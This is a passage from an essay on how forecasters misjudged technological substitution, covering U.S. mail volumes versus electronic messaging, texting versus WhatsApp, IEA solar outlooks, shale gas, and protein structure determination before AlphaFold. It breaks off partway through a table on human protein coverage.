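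Most mail comes from organisations; in OTA's 1977 data, households sent only about 18%. A company with a computer could keep a large mailing list, choose the people most likely to buy, and print a letter to each. A bank could manage millions of credit card accounts, each needing a monthly statement. Computers made this cheaper years before they gave companies another way to reach their customers. Economic growth and postal discounts for presorted mail also helped, so computers don't explain the whole increase in mail. But their effect resembles that of railways, which increased demand for horses because goods sent by train still needed a cart at each end.

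OTA's model did not allow for computers creating more ordinary paper mail. OTA projected ordinary mail's growth from past averages and then subtracted losses to electronic messaging. It did test whether the hybrid service might create new messages, and found that doubling hybrid volume would add about 13 billion pieces in 2000, but it ran no such test for ordinary mail.

The other reason for the delay was that few homes were online. OTA understood the difficulty. If a share p of households has the right equipment, and any household is equally likely to write to any other, then the share of letters that could go electronically is

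p × p = p²

If half of households were equipped, only a quarter of household pairs could exchange electronic messages. A bank sending statements only needs its customers to be equipped, so the share of business mail that can be electronic is limited to p, the share of households equipped. OTA therefore expected letters from organisations to households to go from 5% electronic in 1987 to 75% in 1997, a much faster switch than for letters between households.

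Home computers arrived at about the time OTA expected. Roughly 8% of American households had one in 1984 and 15% in 1989, but most of these machines weren't connected to a network. Only about 18% of households had the internet access needed to receive an electronic letter at home in 1997, the year OTA expected three-quarters of such mail to be electronic. The longest delay OTA tested for fully electronic mail was three years, which added only 10 billion pieces to its figure for 2000.

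The hybrid service was meant to avoid this problem, since only the sender needed a computer. RCA, an electronics company, had predicted 25 billion hybrid messages a year after 20 years. OTA considered that too high and suggested planning for 7 to 17 billion. The Postal Service's version, E-COM, carried about 660,000 messages in its first six months in 1982 and closed in 1985. Computers made hybrid mail faster, but it still had the cost of a letter carrier, and people had no use for it once they were online.

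### Forecasts made once people were going online

By the late 1990s, forecasters had better evidence. Banks cut their mail by 18% between 1996 and 1999, according to American Bankers Association figures in Nextgov's *E-business shortchanges USPS* (2000). First-Class Mail as a whole was still growing, so the total did not show that some of the largest customers were already mailing less.

In 1999, the Postal Service forecast that First-Class Mail would grow by 1.8% a year to a peak in 2002 and then shrink by 2.5% a year through 2008, while advertising would keep total mail growing until 2006 (Ungar, 1999, *U.S. Postal Service*, GAO testimony to Congress). It based the forecast on specific changes, including online banking, bank mergers and advertisers' move to the internet, and accepted that past mailing habits might no longer be a guide.

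This was a very good forecast. First-Class Mail peaked in 2001, at about 104 billion pieces, and total mail peaked in 2006, as predicted. The forecast implied that First-Class volume in 2008 would be about 8% lower than in 1998, and it was about 9% lower. The close match was partly luck, because the decline after the peak was slower than expected at first, and then the recession that began in late 2007 sped it up.

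The Postal Service soon became more pessimistic. Government Executive's *Letter Barrier* (2001) reported that postal managers now expected First-Class Mail to grow by 1.3% a year through 2003 and then fall by 3.6% a year. GAO linked the new forecast to an expectation that about half of mailed bills and payments would eventually go electronic. Chief Marketer's *USPS Sees Drop in Advertising Mail Between 2003 and 2008* quotes a letter from Postmaster General William Henderson, who expected to lose about 25% of First-Class Mail between 2003 and 2008. A fall of 3.6% a year would have added up to about 17% over those five years, and the actual loss was about 7%.

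The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made the next major forecast for the Postal Service, after the recession had cut total mail to 177 billion pieces in 2009. In *Projecting U.S. Mail Volumes to 2020* (2010), BCG rejected the Postal Service's usual method of fitting equations to past volumes, arguing that it breaks down when old trends change. BCG held more than 50 interviews with large mailers, asking what they planned to move online and what was stopping them. It also surveyed consumers online and by phone, asking what they would do if those obstacles went away.

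Many mailers were already pushing customers off paper. One large bank put all new customers online by default and made them go through several steps to get paper statements. A phone company stopped enclosing return envelopes once a customer had paid online. BCG also found that payments were moving online faster than bills, because many people who paid online still wanted a paper bill.

BCG forecast 150 billion pieces of mail for 2020, including about 50 billion of First-Class Mail and 86 billion of advertising and other Standard Mail. The actual total was about 129 billion. The First-Class forecast was almost exactly right, as the actual volume was about 53 billion. Nearly all of the error was in advertising mail, which came to 64 billion. The pandemic explains part of that, but advertising mail had already fallen to about 76 billion in 2019. BCG had also given two lower projections for advertising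 mail in 2020, of 75 and 69 billion, and the actual volume was below both.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1982 | Peak of total mail | By about 1992 | 2006 |
| OTA, 1982 | Total mail in 2000 | 70–110 billion | 208 billion |
| Postal Service, 1999 | Peak of First-Class Mail | 2002 | 2001 |
| Postal Service, 1999 | Peak of total mail | 2006 | 2006 |
| Postmaster General, for 2003–2008 | Fall in First-Class Mail | 25% | 7% |
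| BCG, 2010 | First-Class Mail in 2020 | 50 billion | 53 billion |
| BCG, 2010 | Total mail in 2020 | 150 billion | 129 billion |

The later forecasts were much easier to make. The 1999 forecast was for nine years ahead and BCG's was for eleven, compared with eighteen for OTA's. By 2009, 74% of households had internet access, so BCG only had to estimate how quickly connected people would stop using paper, not when people would get connected.

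First-Class Mail volume fell by another 2.2 billion pieces, or 5.1%, in fiscal 2026, to roughly 40 billion, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Postal Service reports $6.5 billion loss for fiscal 2026* (2026). Revenue still rose by 1.2% because the average price per piece went up by more than 6%. Anyone looking only at revenue would have missed the decline.

### Text messages and WhatsApp

Letters are expensive to handle. OTA put the variable cost of a First-Class letter in 1980 at about 13 cents, out of 20 cents of revenue. A text message holds up to 160 characters and uses so little of a phone network's capacity that, even before any substitute arrived, one more cost the operator almost nothing. Operators still charged for each text or sold monthly bundles.

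WhatsApp, a messaging app launched in 2009, sends messages over a phone's internet connection. It charged some early users about a dollar a year, but each additional message cost nothing extra for someone who already paid for a data plan. If a message uses about a kilobyte, a 500-megabyte plan has room for 500,000 of them. At 10 cents each, the same number of texts would cost $50,000.

For someone without a data plan, WhatsApp breaks even with texting at 150 messages a month if the plan costs $15 a month and each text costs 10 cents. But people mostly bought smartphones and data plans for other reasons, such as browsing the web, and once they had them, WhatsApp was cheaper from the first message. A forecaster looking only at messaging prices would have missed this.

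Phone companies also had a defence that the Postal Service lacked. Texts cost them so little that they could include unlimited texts in a monthly plan and still make money. American operators widely did this, so their customers had less to gain from WhatsApp, except for messages sent abroad.

It is much harder to show that the phone industry failed to foresee WhatsApp. Testing that claim would take a dated forecast of text traffic, from a firm such as Portio Research, Informa or Ovum, and a later count for the same market. Counts from Ofcom, the British regulator, could test a forecast for Britain but not a worldwide one. British text traffic peaked in about 2012 and then fell by more than half. Text messaging is good evidence of how a free message can undercut a paid one, but without a matching forecast and count, it doesn't show how well forecasters did.

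### How far connection explains the timing

WhatsApp had the same p² problem as electronic mail. A text could reach any mobile phone, but a WhatsApp message could only reach someone else who had the app. For a group chat, every member must have it. If half of all people have the app and groups form at random, only 3% of five-person groups can use it. If 90% have it, 59% of those groups can.

Friends and relatives tend to join a messaging app together, so it can be useful within a family or a school long before most of the country has it. WhatsApp made this easier by using phone numbers as identities and checking each new user's address book for people who had already joined. It also ran on smartphones that people already owned, whereas email at home required a computer with an internet connection, which most households didn't have until the 2000s.

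The mail figures support the idea that internet access affected when mail declined. First-Class Mail peaked when about half of American households had internet access, and it then fell by about 1% a year between 2002 and 2006 even though the economy was growing by about 3%. BCG compared countries and found that mail volumes fell about 2% faster in those with the most broadband. It estimated that an extra five percentage points of broadband access in 2020 would reduce First-Class Mail by about 5 billion pieces. Countries with more broadband may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broadband.

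Knowing exactly who would be online wouldn't have been enough for OTA to date the peak in mail correctly. Total mail didn't peak until about five years after half of households were online, because growth in advertising mail outweighed the loss of First-Class Mail. But the share of households online does limit how much mail the internet could have replaced. Mail from organisations to households made up about 53% of the total in OTA's data, and 18% of households were online in 1997. Home internet connections could therefore have replaced at most about a tenth of all mail by that route, however good the software was and however much banks wanted to save on postage.

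## Solar power in official energy outlooks

For about twenty years, official energy forecasters underestimated solar power, even though the cost of panels had been falling steadily for decades. American postal forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected electronic mail far too early.

The best-known projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member governments on energy. Its annual World Energy Outlook covers how much of each fuel the world might use over the coming decades. The incumbents were mainly coal and gas power stations, and the substitute was solar photovoltaics (PV), panels that turn sunlight directly into electricity. Analysts measure the capacity of both in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and 1,000 GW make a terawatt (TW). A large coal or nuclear plant has a capacity of about 1 GW.

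### How modellers set future costs

Long-range energy studies often rely on a model that finds the cheapest mix of technologies able to meet demand, so the results depend heavily on the costs the modellers put in. According to Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021), a guest post by researchers who had reviewed 228 journal articles, modellers usually held the costs of mature technologies roughly constant and let the costs of low-carbon ones fall slowly, mainly as time passed. Low-carbon power therefore stayed more expensive far into the future, and the models' results included little of it.

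On an experience curve, building more solar panels makes them cheaper, which it would not do if cost depended only on the date. The same researchers found that for much of the previous 40 years, solar costs had fallen by an average of around 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity.

Some modellers did use experience curves but restricted them. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes two common restrictions, a limit on how fast a technology can spread and a floor below which its modelled cost cannot fall. Modellers added these because cheaper panels lead to more building, which makes panels cheaper still, and an unrestricted model can project solar growing faster than anyone could physically build it. But nobody had good evidence for where to set the limits, and actual solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors.

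Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, while 15% a year cuts it by 80%, so the average projection implied a 2020 cost nearly four times too high.

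### Projected and actual additions

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the IEA's solar outlooks with what happened and found that every outlook since 2002 had assumed the industry would "hardly grow or even contract" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth*, 2017). Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected little or no growth from there.

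In early 2016, the IEA projected solar additions of 50 GW a year, followed by a levelling off and a decline, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). The world added about 75 GW that year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* found that the central scenarios of the IEA's 2017 and 2018 outlooks held additions at roughly 100 GW a year for two decades. The 2018 edition projected a fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

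The 2022 edition's main scenario had total solar capacity reaching about 3,020 GW in 2030. The world had about 1,185 GW at the end of 2022, so reaching that total required additions of roughly 230 GW a year. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* puts the total at the end of 2025 at about 2,800 GW, which means additions averaged some 540 GW a year. De l'Epine (2026) reported for the IEA's photovoltaics programme that the world had passed 3,000 GW by April 2026. That was about four years ahead of the 2022 scenario.

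| Outlook | Projected additions per year | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW, then a decline | About 75 GW in 2016 |
| 2017 | About 100 GW for two decades | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2022 | About 230 GW to 2030 | About 540 GW in 2023–2025 |
| 2025 | Average of 540 or 650 GW to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The 2025 projections come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, which gives the averages for the outlook's two main scenarios. The 605 GW figure is the IEA's own count, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

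Some statisticians measure solar capacity by the direct current that panels produce, and others by the smaller alternating current that a plant can send to the grid. For 2024, the IEA counted 553 GW of additions, while REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) gives 602 GW. This gap is far too small to explain the errors in the older outlooks.

A study in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* checked every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate but those for solar much too low, pv magazine reported. So the IEA got D, total demand, about right but badly underestimated f, solar's share.

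The latest projections again show annual solar installations staying flat. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3.6 TW of new solar for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If that covers all six calendar years, it averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world added in 2025. This time the solar industry is cautious too. SolarPower Europe, a trade body, expects the market to shrink by 8% in 2026, mainly because China has changed the rules of its solar market and may install 24% less. Its *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026) also lowers the forecast of total capacity in 2030 from 7.1 to 6.6 TW. Forecasters who project no growth in installations every year will eventually be right, and that could happen in 2026.

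### Extending the wrong line

In 1981, when there were only a few years of data on optical fibre, ARINC Research assumed that the cost of fibre would almost stop falling after 1990. Solar forecasters had a good trend to extend in decades of public cost data, but they instead extended the number of gigawatts installed in the latest year.

Koomey, an American energy researcher, pointed out that the flat projections contradict themselves. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years brings the total to 2,400 GW, or about 2.6 doublings. Koomey puts the historical cost decline at 20 to 25% per doubling, so panels would become 44 to 52% cheaper. The outlook was in effect projecting that the price would roughly halve and annual installations would not rise.

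Koomey suspected that the IEA's model had hidden limits on how much variable power a grid could take. Around 2000, he and colleagues had examined the US government's main energy model and, as he recalls, found three layers of arbitrary limits that held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes.

Extrapolating the growth in installations would have produced a forecast that was too high. According to Way and colleagues, solar energy output grew by an average of 44% a year over about 30 years. Additions growing at that rate from 75 GW in 2016 would have reached about 2,000 GW in 2025, more than three times the actual number, though still proportionally closer than a forecast of 50 GW. But the regular relationship was between cost and cumulative output, and a forecaster using it would still have needed a separate estimate of how many more panels people would buy as they got cheaper.

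Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, by one of the researchers behind an analysis in *Nature Energy*, shows that Greenpeace's projections were also consistently too low, so hostility to solar doesn't explain the pattern either. A few groups did project high growth. A 2017 scenario from LUT University in Finland, built to reach fully renewable electricity, had about 3,500 GW of solar in place by 2025, a quarter more than the world had.

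### Experts against cost curves

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tests whether experts forecast technology costs better than simple models do. It compares experts' estimates of future costs, taken from structured surveys, with forecasts from four models that used only past data. Some models tied cost to cumulative deployment and others to time. The researchers ran the models from various past years and checked both sets of forecasts against costs in 2019.

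The test covered six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water). The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

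However, both approaches were too pessimistic. Their middle forecasts were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* suggests that new climate policies and market changes sped up progress beyond anything in the historical data. It also cautions that the test covered one period and a group of technologies whose costs tend to move together. Because all six benefited from the same decade of subsidies, they amount to fewer than six independent tests.

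Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's characteristics than about its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much each project needed customising. They then matched those ratings to the learning rates of similar technologies. When they checked the method on solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. The method could help with technologies that have no cost record yet.

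### A probabilistic experience curve

Rupert Way, who worked on that comparison, also led the 2022 study of the energy transition. Way and colleagues turned the experience curve into a forecast with error bars. In simplified form, their model is

ln C(t+1) = ln C(t) − b × [ln n(t+1) − ln n(t)] + ε(t)

This applies the earlier experience-curve formula one year at a time and adds a random shock, ε. A technology with a volatile past gets larger shocks, and one with a short record gets a less certain exponent, b. Both widen the forecast range, as does looking further ahead.

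Earlier work had tested the method on 50 technologies. The researchers picked dates in the past, used only the data available at each date, and made about 6,000 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. In later tests on solar, wind and batteries, most of the actual costs fell within the 95% ranges. Those tests used the actual deployment figures for the forecast years, so they show that the method can forecast cost when deployment is known, but not that anyone could have forecast the deployment.

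The method doesn't forecast falling costs for every technology. Way and colleagues found that most technologies' costs have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas prices are about where they were 140 years ago, and nuclear power, once advertised as "too cheap to meter", has become more expensive. The researchers therefore modeled fossil fuel prices as fluctuating around a long-run level.

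They then estimated the cost of three paths for the world's energy system up to 2070. In the fast transition, solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen replace fossil fuels by around 2050. In the slower one, this takes until around 2070, and in the third path fossil fuels stay dominant. The fast transition saves an expected $12 trillion compared with the third path at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about $5 trillion at 5%. Discounting gives future money less weight, so a dollar spent in 2050 counts as 67 cents in 2021 at the lower rate and 24 cents at the higher one. The savings exclude any benefit from avoiding climate damage. The researchers put the chance that the fast transition is cheaper at roughly 80%.

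These totals are less reliable than the cost curves behind them. The researchers chose the three deployment paths themselves, and they assumed that grid equipment would cost the same per unit as today because they had too little data to do otherwise. They describe their assumptions as conservative and the savings as a lower bound. But no one can backtest the cost of rebuilding the whole energy system the way the researchers backtested the costs of individual technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, adds that reasonable modellers can use the same learning rate and still get quite different projections, for instance if they disagree about how much progress in one variant helps another.

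### Are the outlooks forecasts?

The IEA's answer to its critics is that it wasn't forecasting. IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) describes the outlook as a set of scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Someone making a forecast estimates what will happen, while someone building a scenario works out what would happen under certain conditions. To get from one to the other, a reader has to add the probability of each set of conditions:

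expected additions = Σ p(i) × Q(i)

where Q(i) is the amount of solar built under policies i and p(i) is the probability that governments adopt them. For example, suppose the world would add 100 GW a year under present plans and 200 GW under stronger ones, and stronger ones are 70% likely. The right forecast is then 170 GW, even though the 100 GW scenario contains no mistake.

Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, explain that the outlook's stated policies scenario includes policies that governments say they intend to introduce and that the IEA thinks they will probably carry out. The current policies scenario includes only policies already in law. The IEA dropped the current policies scenario in 2020 because it was "difficult to imagine", then revived it in 2025 after pressure from the United States, which pays 14% of its budget. American critics called business as usual the "likely scenario",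 so at least these critics were reading the outlook as a forecast.

The IEA's reply has some merit, because governments strengthened their support for solar after many of the outlooks came out. The expected fall in Chinese installations in 2026 also shows how much policy still matters. RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that wind and solar will probably need sustained policy support to keep up their recent growth.

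But the reply explains only part of the error. A scenario with fixed policies still needs realistic costs, and Koomey objected that projected additions stayed flat even as panels got cheaper. The 2022 edition also had a net-zero scenario, which assumed much stronger climate policies than governments have since adopted. It reached about 5,050 GW of solar in 2030. SolarPower Europe projects 6,600 GW for the same year, which is probably at least as high after allowing for the different ways of counting. If solar does as well under weak policies as the IEA expected under very strong ones, the IEA's modellers underestimated the technology itself.

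The IEA also publishes five-year market outlooks, which it does present as forecasts. These also had a history of seriously understating installations, according to PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?*. Recent ones have been closer. In October 2025 the IEA expected nearly 600 GW of installations for that year, though nine months had already passed.

Forecasts that start from past growth instead of policy have a different weakness: their ranges are very wide. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis, studies 120 historical cases of technologies spreading. It forecasts that solar will produce about 80,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2050, up from 2,800 in 2025, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000. It also finds that the usual way of fitting an S-curve tends to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30%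 of the growth has happened.

### Free sunlight, expensive grids

Once a solar panel is installed, another kilowatt-hour from it costs almost nothing. The same is true of a WhatsApp message or a call on a half-empty fibre, but a panel's output is limited, so its owner can't spread the fixed cost over as many units as customers want. In 2025 the world's panels produced about 2,800 TWh from an average capacity of around 2.5 TW, or roughly 1,100 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt installed. That is 13% of what they would produce in constant full sun. Producing more electricity requires more panels, land and wiring, so solar's average cost depends mostly on what it costs to build.

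The timing of its output also limits solar power. Panels in the same region all produce most around midday, and if the grid can't use the power, operators have to switch some of them off, which is called curtailment. If a plant loses 10% of its output this way, each remaining unit costs 11% more. De l'Epine reports that solar probably supplies more than 20% of electricity in over ten countries, and that curtailment now affects both profits and how far solar can spread.

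Batteries can move midday power to the evening, and better grids can carry it to places that need it. The world added about 110 GW of batteries in 2025, according to IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. But for every dollar that companies and governments invest in power generation, they now spend about 40 cents on grids, down from 60 cents a decade ago, according to IEA figures in Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030* (2025). In the IEA's current policies scenario, solar additions stall near 2024 levels, mainly because of trouble fitting solar into the grid, pv magazine reports. A limit of this kind seemed arbitrary to Koomey when solar produced a small share of the world's electricity, but it is more plausible now that the share is over 8%.

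Solar has not yet displaced coal the way fibre displaced satellite telephone calls. From 2019 to the 2025 outlook, demand for coal grew faster than demand for oil or gas. This may be starting to change. In 2025, renewable and nuclear generation grew by more than electricity demand did, so fossil-fuelled generation fell slightly. A forecaster who ignored solar in 2015 would have badly underestimated solar, but their coal forecast would have been much less wrong.

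### Shale gas

In the United States, coal lost much of its market to natural gas, a substitute with an ordinary marginal cost. In the mid-2000s, energy planners generally expected gas to stay scarce and expensive, and companies were preparing to import more of it by ship. Coal looked like the cheaper fuel for new power stations. In 2007 the Department of Energy listed about 150 proposed coal plants.

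Meanwhile, drillers were learning to get gas out of shale, a dense rock that had been too costly to exploit. They drilled sideways through the rock and cracked it with high-pressure water and sand. The average American gas price fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012. Developers cancelled most of the planned coal plants, and coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to about 16% in 2023. The recession, rising construction costs and the prospect of carbon limits also hurt the coal projects, and wind and solar later took part of the market.

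Shale gas was never close to free, because output from a shale well drops steeply in its first few years and producers have to keep paying for new wells. But a price cut of about two-thirds was enough to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, because utilities could run their existing gas plants more and their coal plants less. Shale gas was also easy to miss in the statistics, because it is the same fuel as gas from older wells and planners' charts comparing coal with gas didn't show it separately.

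## Protein structures from the laboratory and from AlphaFold

Unlike solar forecasters, who made little use of decades of cost data, biologists who forecast when they would know the shapes of most proteins extended their long-run trend. One group also checked that this method would have worked in the past. Their forecasts still missed AlphaFold, a computer program that supplied most of the missing shapes between 2020 and 2022.

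A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Its structure is the position of every atom in that shape. The structure helps explain what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. For example, chemists used the structure of an HIV enzyme to design the first protease inhibitors, a class of AIDS drugs. By 2000, biologists could read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding its structure was slow and expensive.

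The main laboratory method is X-ray crystallography. Researchers put the protein's gene into microbes, which make the protein. The researchers then purify it and crystallize it, so that many copies line up in a regular pattern. They fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the atoms' positions from how the rays scatter. The scattering gives only part of the information they need, so they often borrow the rest from a related protein with a known structure. Any of these steps can fail, and many proteins never form a usable crystal. Science (2008) reported that the structural biologist Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues needed more than two years in the early 1990s to solve the structure of GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold.

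### The Protein Structure Initiative

In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the Protein Structure Initiative, which tried to determine protein structures in large numbers. Its director, John Norvell, wrote in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* that its mission was to make the structures of most proteins "easily available from knowledge of their amino acid sequences".

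Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes, so once a laboratory has measured one member of a family, a computer can use it as a template for the others. Biologists call this homology modelling. The initiative therefore concentrated on large families with no measured member instead of trying to measure every protein.

Norvell put the plan's cost at $600 million over ten years. The first $270 million paid for 1,200 structures, or about $225,000 each, including the robots and other equipment. The programme's early goal was 10,000 structures in ten years, which its leaders later admitted was little more than an optimistic guess.

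Costs did fall at the initiative's centres. In *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, Chandonia and Brenner (2006) reported that traditional laboratories spent roughly $250,000 to $300,000 per structure, while the centres averaged $138,000 in the year to January 2005 and the most productive one averaged $67,000. But the centres solved smaller proteins. After adjusting for size, Chandonia and Brenner estimated that the centres' costs were 66 to 85% of the traditional level. The cost per new protein family was much higher than the cost per structure, because many structures belonged to families that already had a solved structure. The centres had spent an average of $1.0 million per new family since 2000, compared with $1.5 to $5.5 million in traditional laboratories.

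By 2008 the initiative's supporters were quoting $66,000 per structure. That figure probably left out much of the cost, since the programme was spending about $80 million a year to produce 600 to 800 structures, or $100,000 to $133,000 each.

The initiative received about $70 million a year over its life, according to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*. Over 15 years, that comes to about $1 billion. The programme's own archive, the PSI Structural Biology Knowledgebase (2017), gives a final count of 6,920 structures (5,472 of them distinct), so the average cost was about $150,000 per structure. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) gives a higher total of more than 9,400, which would lower the average to about $110,000.

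Many biologists thought this was poor value. A review panel concluded in 2007 that the large centres were "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research". It also called the task open-ended, because geneticists kept finding new protein families. More than half the families in one survey of ocean DNA were new. In 2013, for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold, NIH announced that it would wind the programme down. It cited tight budgets and an advisory council's view that the programme had run its course.

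### Two forecasts of coverage

Researchers measured progress by structural coverage, the share of known protein sequences for which they had either a measured structure or a good enough template. Counted by residue, it is

coverage = residues that match a measured structure / all residues in the database

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Structural genomics is the largest contributor of novel structural leverage*, calculated this for a database of 5.7 million sequences as it stood in February 2008. They counted a residue as covered if it fell in a stretch that closely resembled the sequence of a measured protein. A match that close would be expected by chance less than once in ten billion searches of the whole database. Laboratories had measured fewer than 1% of the proteins, but templates covered about 40% of residues.

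The team considered 80% to be complete, because the remaining fifth included loose linking segments, stretches with no fixed shape and some proteins that were very hard to crystallise. Coverage had been growing by about 2.5 percentage points a year, so the time left was

(80 − 40) / 2.5 = 16 years

which their abstract rounds to about 15.

Nair and colleagues, many of whom worked at the initiative's centres, called the assumption of constant growth "overly optimistic". The centres had already tackled most of the largest suitable families, each new structure was adding less coverage than before, and the remaining proteins were probably harder. The centres had succeeded with fewer than 30% of the families they targeted. However, extending the growth from 1994 to 2000 forward would have correctly predicted coverage in 2008. This was a better test than most of the forecasters in the earlier cases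 gave their trends, but it could only show that laboratories had kept up their pace until 2008.

Khafizov and colleagues (2014), in *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe*, were less hopeful. They found that coverage, including proteins for which a reliable homology model was possible, had risen from 30% to 40% in ten years. At that rate, it would take 15 years, until about 2029, to reach about 55%, the level they considered necessary for significant insight into what proteins do. The initiative and similar programmes abroad had produced only about 10% of new structures but half of the new coverage, so without them the same progress would take about twice as long, until the mid-2040s. One of the forecasters, Steven Almo, ran a centre that was about to lose its funding.

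The rate was slower mainly because Khafizov and colleagues measured coverage of a growing database, while Nair and colleagues had frozen theirs. Sequence databases grew 100-fold between 2000 and 2015, to 60 million entries, according to *Modularity of Protein Folds as a Tool for Template-Free Modeling of Structures*. Laboratories had to keep solving structures from new families just to stop coverage from falling.

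In both forecasts, a residue counted as covered only if somebody had measured the structure of its protein or a related one. Computer models built without a template added nothing to coverage, however accurate they were. This definition was sensible in 2009, when such models worked only for small proteins, but it meant that the coverage figures could not show the substitute improving.

### The 614 families

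The best early sign came from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. In *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data*, Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues (2017) built computer models for 614 (about 12%) of 5,211 protein families that had no known structure and no usable template.

Their method inferred a protein's shape from its evolution. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching change in the other more likely to survive. A computer can compare many related sequences, find pairs of positions that tend to change together, and look for a fold that puts those positions close to each other.

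This only works if there are enough different sequences to compare. The group's measure was

Nf = number of distinct sequence clusters / √(protein length)

and its models were reliable when Nf was at least 64. For a protein of 225 residues, that means about 960 clusters. Only 8% of the unsolved families had that many in the standard database. The group then added sequences from metagenomics, in which researchers read all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without separating the organisms, and the share rose to 25%. Geneticists had collected this DNA mostly for other reasons, so an analyst following only structural biology could easily have overlooked it.

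Laboratories later solved structures from six families that the group had modelled in earlier work, and from five of the 614 families while the paper was in preparation. The models were close to the measured structures in all eleven cases.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues wrote that they had provided what the Protein Structure Initiative originally set out to provide, "at a fraction of the cost". The initiative's centres had averaged $1.0 million per new family up to 2005. At that rate, 614 families would have cost about $600 million, the initiative's entire planned budget for ten years. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because laboratory structures are more accurate and laboratory costs had fallen since 2005. But even a tenth of that sum would have been a lot for a computing project.

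If we treat the unsolved families as the market, 12% is just past the share at which Fisher and Pry started timing a takeover. Ovchinnikov and colleagues also extrapolated the growth in sequence data, and expected most families to have enough sequences for accurate modelling within several years. They wrote that their result had been "not at all apparent 5 years ago", though several groups had published the underlying idea in 2011 and 2012. A careful forecaster in 2014 could have found those papers, but would have had little reason to expect the method to work for hundreds of families.

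### AlphaFold 2 and the end of the old trend

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences, and assessors compare their predictions with the measured shapes. John Moult, who runs the contest, called the first round "embarrassing". The main score is

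GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of residues within one ångström of their measured position, P2 the percentage within two, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom.

The best team's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no useful template, was about 40 in 2016. The first version of AlphaFold, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as roughly competitive with laboratory measurement.

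AlphaFold 2 also compares related sequences, but it uses a neural network instead of hand-written rules to turn the comparison into a shape. Its developers trained the network on about 170,000 measured structures, from which it learned how patterns in sequences correspond to positions in space. The program also estimates its own accuracy for each residue on a scale from 0 to 100. Its developers advise users to ignore the coordinates of any residue that scores below 50.

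DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021 and expanded the database to more than 200 million proteins in July 2022. The initiative had also offered more than 20 million homology models, so the AlphaFold database was about ten times as large. The more important change was that AlphaFold could often produce an accurate model when no template existed.

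Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, measured the effect on human proteins.

| Human proteins | Before AlphaFold | With AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
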